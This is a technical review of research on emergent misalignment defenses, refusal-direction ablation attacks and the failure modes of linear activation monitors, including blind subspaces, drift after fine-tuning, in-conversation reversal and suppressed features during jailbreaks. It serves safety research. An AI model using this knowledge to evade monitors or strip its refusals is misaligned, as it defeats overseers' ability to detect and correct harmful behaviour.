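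A common explanation for inoculation prompting and preventative steering is that the prompt or vector already accounts for the trait in the training data, leaving less for the weights to learn. If so, adding the prompt or vector should lower the loss on that data before training begins. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts reduced the average loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, but preventative steering at its main strength raised it to 3.97.

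The rise makes sense if the vector supplies more of the trait than the data call for. If an experimenter adds αv at every token, the slope of the loss L as α increases is

dL/dα = Σ ⟨gradient at token t, v⟩

The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the total push along v changes sign. Training still increases the model's own projection on v below that strength and reduces it above. In the experiment, the loss was lowest at α = 0.75, but the main defense used α = 2, so it works partly by overshooting the minimum, which inoculation prompts do not seem to do.

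### How well these methods work, and what they cost

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods at strengths that caused similar side effects. To measure side effects, they rewrote every malicious training answer in capital letters. A perfectly selective defense would stop the model from becoming malicious but still let it learn to write in capitals. The table shows the results after three epochs on strongly malicious answers. The last column is for a model that earlier fine-tuning had already made malicious. It compares further training with each defense to further training without one.

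| Defense during training | Malice score from a normal start (0–100) | Capital letters learned | Change in score for a model already malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 99.4% | |
| Preventative steering, α = 2 | 33.3 | 50.8% | −61.0 |
| Inoculation, three alternating prompts | 31.6 | 54.8% | −0.7 |

Both defenses blocked about two thirds of the malice and about half of the harmless capitalization habit. Stronger versions prevented nearly all of the malice but also most of the capitalization. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, similarly object that these methods reduce a model's ability to learn the narrow behavior in its training data. A developer who uses them on a dataset with a harmful side effect may therefore lose some of the useful behavior the model was meant to learn.

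Only preventative steering removed much of a trait the model already had. A single fixed inoculation prompt prevented traits better than three alternating ones. It also removed some of a milder existing trait, but much less than steering did.

Neither method was better in every case. In Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation reduced the malice score to 0.9, while preventative steering reduced it only to 55.8. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the score for making up facts only from 99.3 to 86.0, even though it reversed the gradient's push along that trait's direction. The gradient's direction is therefore an imperfect predictor of whether a defense will work.

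Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or a penalty on changes to the model's output, for a similar loss of the trained behavior. But BLOCK-EM's weakness appears with longer training, so comparing the methods over a standard training run does not show which stays effective longest. In Grant and colleagues' three-epoch runs, the malice score plateaued early under preventative steering and rose gradually under inoculation. This hints that steering may stay effective longer, though the model and data differed from those in the BLOCK-EM experiment.

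Another weakness of inoculation prompting is that the model may still show the trait when something like the training prompt appears. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes earlier work in which restoring or paraphrasing the inoculation prompt brought back the broader misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment by Bejjani on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment in normal use also triggered it most strongly when they reappeared, with a nearly perfect correlation.

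In Grant and colleagues' experiments, random and neutral prompts prevented almost none of the malice, so the model does not simply tie the trait to any unusual context. But when they tested defended models with a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of the remaining malice disappeared, so some of it did depend on context. Testing in the wrong context could make a defense look better than it is.

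*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a training stage before the model sees the harmful data. In one comparison, the rate of misalignment outside the training domain was 17%, compared with 41% without the intervention. Inoculation prompting worked about as well.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Developers can also use rerouting deliberately to protect a behavior they want. Anyone who can run an open model on their own hardware can ablate the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Several groups have therefore trained models to refuse harmful requests while that direction is ablated, so that the models have to produce refusals another way.

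In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction at each layer and removed it during some of the training on harmful requests. They recomputed the directions every four training steps, because the model's activations kept changing. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers when they ablated its refusal direction after training.

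| Model | Original | Refusal training alone | Refusal training with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Training on more refusal examples alone did little for Llama, so most of its improvement came from the ablation during training. The defended Llama gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time without any attack, so the ablation attack added only about 3 points. The attack still changed how the model wrote. In examples from Yu and colleagues, answers opened in a playful tone that sounded like the start of compliance, then refused.

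*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which ablates one fixed direction at random layers and tokens during training. In Llama-3-8B, it cut the ablation attack's success rate from 92.5% to 0.2%. When the direction was recomputed during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on the details of training, and the earlier method may not be easy to repeat.

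In Llama-2-7B, the attack's success rate fell only from 90.4% to 36.9% when Xie and colleagues computed a new refusal direction from the defended model. When they used the original model's direction, the attack never succeeded. Refusal therefore no longer depended on the old direction, but ablating a new one could still remove much of it. Ordinary refusal training had a similar effect in this model. The attack succeeded 20.7% of the time with the old direction and 73.3% with a newly computed one. Fine-tuning can thus make an earlier measurement of a direction out of date even when it does not target that direction, which also matters for monitoring.

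The protection also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Llama-3-8B refused 20% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests when trained without ablation, 28.5% at the recommended setting, and 49.5% when the researchers ablated the direction everywhere. Resistance to ablation also did not stop the model from continuing harmful text. DeepRefusal normally includes training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Without those examples, the model still resisted ablation completely, but it continued an attacker's harmful opening 83.7% of the time.

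In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the process to build up several independent ways of refusing. In each of ten rounds, they searched for a direction that controlled refusal in the current model, ablated it together with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse anyway. With all ten directions ablated, the finished Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests. A version trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but it depended on them to refuse, and ablating all ten raised its rate of harmful answers to 97%.

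This is the clearest evidence that training can move a behavior away from a whole set of blocked directions, but it is less clear where the behavior went. The last five directions were hardly active when the model read harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot find. Yet when they used optimization to search the finished model for one more direction, ablating it alone led to harmful answers 17% of the time, a higher rate than for the ten directions the model had trained without.

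Their tests also show how much such results vary. They could not reliably reproduce Yu and colleagues' method. For DeepRefusal, ablating the usual mean-difference direction succeeded 1% of the time in Llama-2-7B and 16% in Llama-3-8B, the opposite of the pattern Xie and colleagues found. Some models trained without any ablation tolerated it about as well. One Llama-3-8B model trained to recover from harmful openings gave harmful answers 2% of the time after the mean-difference direction was ablated and 16% after an optimized direction was ablated.

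The same flexibility could work against a safeguard. Fine-tuning a model on harmful role-play while capping its persona direction would reward it for expressing the persona in other ways, just as these methods reward refusal by other routes. None of these experiments tested a cap, so how quickly that would happen is unknown.

How easily one direction controls a behavior may depend on how varied the original training examples were. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied this in a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Refusals in training data often start with the same few words, which concentrates the training signal and the resulting refusal features in a few directions. Labunets measured this with the stable rank, which is 1 when all the change lies along one direction and 4 when it is spread equally over four directions. Fine-tuning on refusals with more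 varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to ablate. A developer might therefore make refusal less dependent on one direction without ablating anything during training, although the evidence so far comes from one small model.

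## What a monitor on a fixed direction can miss

Fine-tuning can move a behavior onto directions that a fixed penalty or ablation doesn't affect, and a monitor on the old directions might not detect the change. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, other latents at the blocked layer could still control the misalignment after it returned. A monitor can also fail without further training, because a single projection measures only one component of an activation with thousands of entries.

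### Two personas with the same score

A monitor on a unit vector v scores an activation h by ⟨h,v⟩. If u is any vector at right angles to v, then

⟨h + u, v⟩ = ⟨h,v⟩ + ⟨u,v⟩ = ⟨h,v⟩

so h and h + u get the same score, however long u is. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the possible vectors u fill a space of 4,095 dimensions, which is the monitor's blind subspace.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) runs from role-played characters to the Assistant, and a perpendicular direction, w = (0.8, −0.6, 0), represents kindness. A model playing a gentle doctor has the activation (3, −1, 2), and the same model playing a sadistic doctor has (−1.8, 2.6, 2). Both activations have a projection of 1 on v, so a threshold on v will flag both characters or neither, even though the gentle doctor's projection on w is 3 and the sadistic doctor's is −3.

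### What the Assistant Axis leaves out

Real personas also differ in ways that one axis doesn't capture. Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which their role vectors vary most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance. The first component resembled the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. Some of the other components separate characters that a safety monitor ought to tell apart. In Qwen, the third component has caregivers and counselors at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other.

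The researchers tested how well the axis predicts harm by giving a model one of 275 roles and an unrelated opening question, then measuring the projection of its answer onto the axis. They then asked each of 440 harmful questions as the second turn. Across 2,750 openings, the correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. Sampling noise can explain little of the rest, because each rate averages over 440 questions. The role itself also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

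A high score is more useful than the correlation suggests. Activations near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, so a high score is fairly reassuring, at least in a model that nobody has fine-tuned since. A low score is ambiguous because the projection also fell in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, and the content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of its variance. A monitor that flags low scores could therefore flag many harmless conversations because of their topic.

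Danilov and colleagues studied which SAE latents make up a persona in Gemma 3 4B. They compared the default Assistant with four role-played characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. They filtered out latents that reacted to the wording of the prompt or did not distinguish the settings. Among the remaining latents, the role-played characters kept a core of the Assistant's and added their own. Role-play shared 30 latents with the Assistant at layer 9, 44 at layer 17 and 24 at layer 22, while stories shared only 1, 7 and 4 at those layers.

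The number of added latents for a particular subject, such as animals or teaching, rose from 2 at layer 9 to 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22, so a monitor at layer 17, the middle layer, would be too early to read many of them. Danilov and colleagues also found latents that separate a detached Assistant from a model immersed in a character, and they link these latents to drift along the Assistant Axis. If the axis mainly tracks immersion, it would make sense that an angel and a demon score alike. But none of the four characters was malicious, so the experiment doesn't show which latents a harmful persona adds.

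Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to change a persona in two separate ways. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) compared the activity of 2 million SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after such training. Latents for misaligned personas became more active, as OpenAI had found earlier, and latents related to answering questions and giving helpful advice became less active. Adding back the latent whose activity had fallen most reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

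Steering with the misaligned-persona latents could both cause and remove misalignment. Many of the best assistant latents could also remove it when added, but subtracting them from the original model caused it only to a limited extent. A fall in the assistant latents' activation might therefore mean that the model has lost some protection without yet behaving badly. A monitor on only the misaligned-persona latents would miss this fall, and a monitor on only the assistant latents would not show whether a harmful persona had taken over.

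### Old directions in a fine-tuned model

Early results on persona vectors were encouraging for monitoring fine-tuned models. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifts a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then expresses the corresponding trait. They also proposed projecting training data onto these vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

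Even when a monitor's score correlates strongly with behavior, two models can score alike and behave differently. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they fixed seven directions in each of four models, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. During fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's average activation had moved along each one. A single combination of the seven accounted for 78.6% of the variance in this movement. Yet two fine-tuned Llama models that had moved equally far along that combination gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time, so a monitor that tracked only that combination would have missed the difference.

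A direction can also stop matching the concept it was meant to measure when the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear monitors on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. Duan measured each monitor's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Rounding the weights to save memory lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a model with rounded weights did so in 54%.

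The result depended heavily on what the monitor was meant to detect. The table covers all the updates together.

| What the monitor detects | Cases losing at least 0.05 AUC | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
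| Requests a model should refuse | 8% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The last column matters most in practice because a monitor run on millions of conversations must have a low false-alarm rate. For high-stakes situations, the AUC hardly changed, but the monitor missed considerably more cases. The most stable monitor learned to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording, so it may detect what the user asked for rather than whether the model is about to refuse. Its stability therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that refusal training can change the direction a model uses to refuse.

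Monitors that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was still there but had moved partly off the old direction. In a smaller check, monitors that read the model's answers lost more AUC than those that read prompts (0.082 against 0.030). This is a concern for persona monitors, which usually read answers.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much less damage. Tsatsos trained monitors for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the monitors' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

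The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both used a prompt collection called XSTest, and Duan's monitor trained on XSTest was also the most stable of the four. The token that a monitor reads may matter too. Duan read the final token of the formatted prompt, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain text. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that monitors for a text's authorship transferred between base and final models with little loss at the text's own tokens, but only partially at the position where the model is about to answer.

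### How much a rotation costs

Tsatsos gives a formula that shows why a fairly large rotation can do little harm. Suppose the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. If activations vary equally in all directions, a monitor that points at an angle θ from the best direction keeps a share cos θ of that separation. The AUC is then

AUC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

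where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to its argument. The table shows the result when the best direction separates the classes by 3 standard deviations.

| Angle from the best direction | Separation kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.97 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 74° | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 88° | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The monitors on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts from the angles. Tsatsos points out that some of the rotation may have been at right angles to the monitor's direction, where it doesn't affect the score. If so, the blind subspace made the monitor more robust.

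The larger angles in the table come from a different comparison, in which *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) estimated a separate misalignment direction for Qwen2.5-32B models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. After the activations were rescaled to vary equally in all directions, the code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, an angle of about 74°. The other pairs had similarities of 0.03 to 0.12. Repeated training runs on the same insecure code gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs explains only a small part of the difference.

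If the formula holds here, a monitor built from the insecure-code model would detect medical misalignment poorly, and one built from the financial model would hardly detect sports misalignment at all. Drake and Eberstadt found the same pattern with ablation, though they did not test monitors. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing the code direction did not.

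Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found much more overlap in Qwen2.5-14B. Training on medical, financial and sports advice moved the models in similar directions. Their changes scored 0.90 on an index of shared movement, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. The studies differ in model size, training method and measure of overlap, so it is still unclear whether one direction could cover several kinds of misalignment.

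Nadaf also identified a small set of persona directions before any fine-tuning, by having the model read identical answers attributed to a reckless or a cautious speaker. Removing these directions from an already misaligned model reduced its misaligned answers by 36%, so much of the behavior may depend on other directions. A monitor can still work, because its directions only have to correlate with the behavior, not cause all of it.

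The persona directions had a cosine similarity of 0.565 with the Assistant direction. When Nadaf removed only the part of them perpendicular to the Assistant direction throughout fine-tuning, misalignment still fell from 27.7% to zero. A monitor on the Assistant Axis therefore seems to miss some of what is necessary for training to produce misalignment. With the full set of directions, though, the same intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the effect may extend beyond misalignment.

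*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions taken from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B still steered the finished chat model. A monitor that uses such a direction may still become inaccurate, because training may shift the normal range of the model's projection onto it. A threshold set on the old range would then be wrong.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

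Prompting can mislead a monitor while the weights stay fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". They inserted each possible answer after the question, read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", and summed the margin over the questions:

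margin = score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer

Suppose the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the nonfactual answer scores −2. The margin is 4, and a threshold of zero classifies both correctly. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1.5, the margin becomes −2.5 and the same threshold misclassifies both.

This happened when the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The classifier might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples added. They then tested it on longer conversations, including one in which a model makes spiritual claims about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the scores for chakra questions had reversed, while those for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy followed the same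 pattern, falling from 78% to 0% on chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general facts.

Replaying a script written by another model had much the same effect as the model's own conversation. In a scripted argument between two AI characters about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even when they contained similar claims. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations change with the role the model is playing.

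On that view, the direction might always have represented what the current speaker would treat as true, rather than what is factual. The two match only while the speaker is an ordinary assistant. The monitor gives the wrong answer in the same conversations whether the direction's meaning changed or the researchers mislabeled it from the start.

The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so tests on small models may understate the problem. The reversal also affects interventions. A push toward answering "yes" worked as intended with no prior conversation and roughly as intended after a conversation about consciousness, but it had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation.

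Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations and studied factuality and ethics, not personas. In the case studies by Lu and colleagues, low projections on the Assistant Axis still coincided with harmful answers late in long conversations. This suggests that the axis kept its meaning there, but the researchers had picked those conversations to illustrate drift.

### Signals that other features suppress

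A monitor can also give a low score when the prompt does activate the concept. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) studied features that help a model refuse harmful requests. Each feature becomes active only when its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2. A harmless prompt might supply an input of 1, leaving the feature off. A harmful prompt might supply 5 while other features subtract 4, which also leaves 1. A monitor on that feature gives the same reading for both prompts, even though the model detected something relevant to refusal in the harmful one.

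In five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, switching off just one of these features turned up to 82.5% of refusals into harmful answers. During successful jailbreaks, the suppression acting on the features with the most suppressed potential rose to two to four times its usual level, and their activation fell by up to 80%. When Swain and Dutta strengthened the suppression directly, without changing the prompt, the models also complied more often. Suppression therefore causes some of the compliance, and a monitor on these features would tend not to fire during successful jailbreaks, when it is most needed.

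A second monitor on harmfulness could still catch the jailbreaks described in *Minionese*, which suppress refusal but leave the model's representation of harm intact.

### Telling the failures apart

A missed detection looks the same from outside whatever its cause, but the remedies differ.

| What went wrong | What the monitor reads | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction never covered the difference | Equal scores for different conduct | A second direction separates the cases in the original model |
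| Training moved the information | Weaker separation between the classes | A monitor retrained on the new model works again |
| The direction reversed in context | Clear separation, in the wrong order | Labeled examples from the same conversation fall on the wrong sides |
| Other features suppressed the signal | A low score, as if the concept were absent | Measuring the positive and negative inputs separately shows both to be large |

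Retraining a monitor works well when the information has moved, but poorly when the scores have reversed. In the chakra conversation, the scores reversed for one topic but not for general facts, so flipping the monitor's sign would correct the scores on that topic and make the scores on general facts wrong. A monitor would need to account for the topic or the role, or read another feature that doesn't depend on them.

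### What helps

Nghiem and colleagues provide good evidence for monitoring several directions together. Using fine-tuning runs on four datasets, they trained a monitor to predict the rate of misaligned answers from movement along all seven trait directions. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, and outperformed a monitor that used only the main axis.

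The false-alarm rate probably makes the method look better than it is, because roughly 60% of the safe checkpoints came from one of the three datasets, which failed to make the models misaligned and barely moved them. In a separate comparison, harmless fine-tuning also moved a model a long way, though the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous training. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the movement reached its full size within ten steps, so it no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. They warn that a new model or training method may require recalibration.

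Combining the directions in one predictor also keeps false alarms down. Seven independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs would together flag 6.8% of them (1 − 0.99⁷). But the predictor must be trained on examples of misaligned models, and it may miss kinds of misalignment that those examples lack.

Refitting a monitor after the model changes works well and can be done without new labels. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabeled prompts and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Applying the old monitor to the mapped activations repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. A monitor counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the monitors for personal information and harmful requests returned to about their original accuracy. The method uses the old model's activations,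 so a developer needs to keep the old model or save its activations on a set of reference prompts.

A monitor's threshold needs checking even if the direction still works. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection. At their default threshold, the monitors flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous.

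Behavioral checks test the model's output directly, so they can catch changes that the chosen directions miss. They would have distinguished the two Llama models with equal scores, and asking about chakras revealed the reversal in Gemma. They take more work than a projection, so Nghiem and colleagues propose using the monitor to decide when to run them. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, the monitor raised an alarm by the time misalignment crossed the 6% threshold. In the other four, the alarm came late or not at all, which is a reason to run some checks on a fixed schedule too.

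*Knowingly Wrong* describes research which found that diluting the bad data or adding harmless fine-tuning afterward can, like inoculation prompting, make a model look safe on generic questions while it still misbehaves on prompts that resemble its training data. A developer who knows what a model was trained on should therefore include prompts in that style when testing it. The developer should also repeat the questions late in long conversations, because the evidence from Gemma suggests that both the answers and the monitor may have changed by then.
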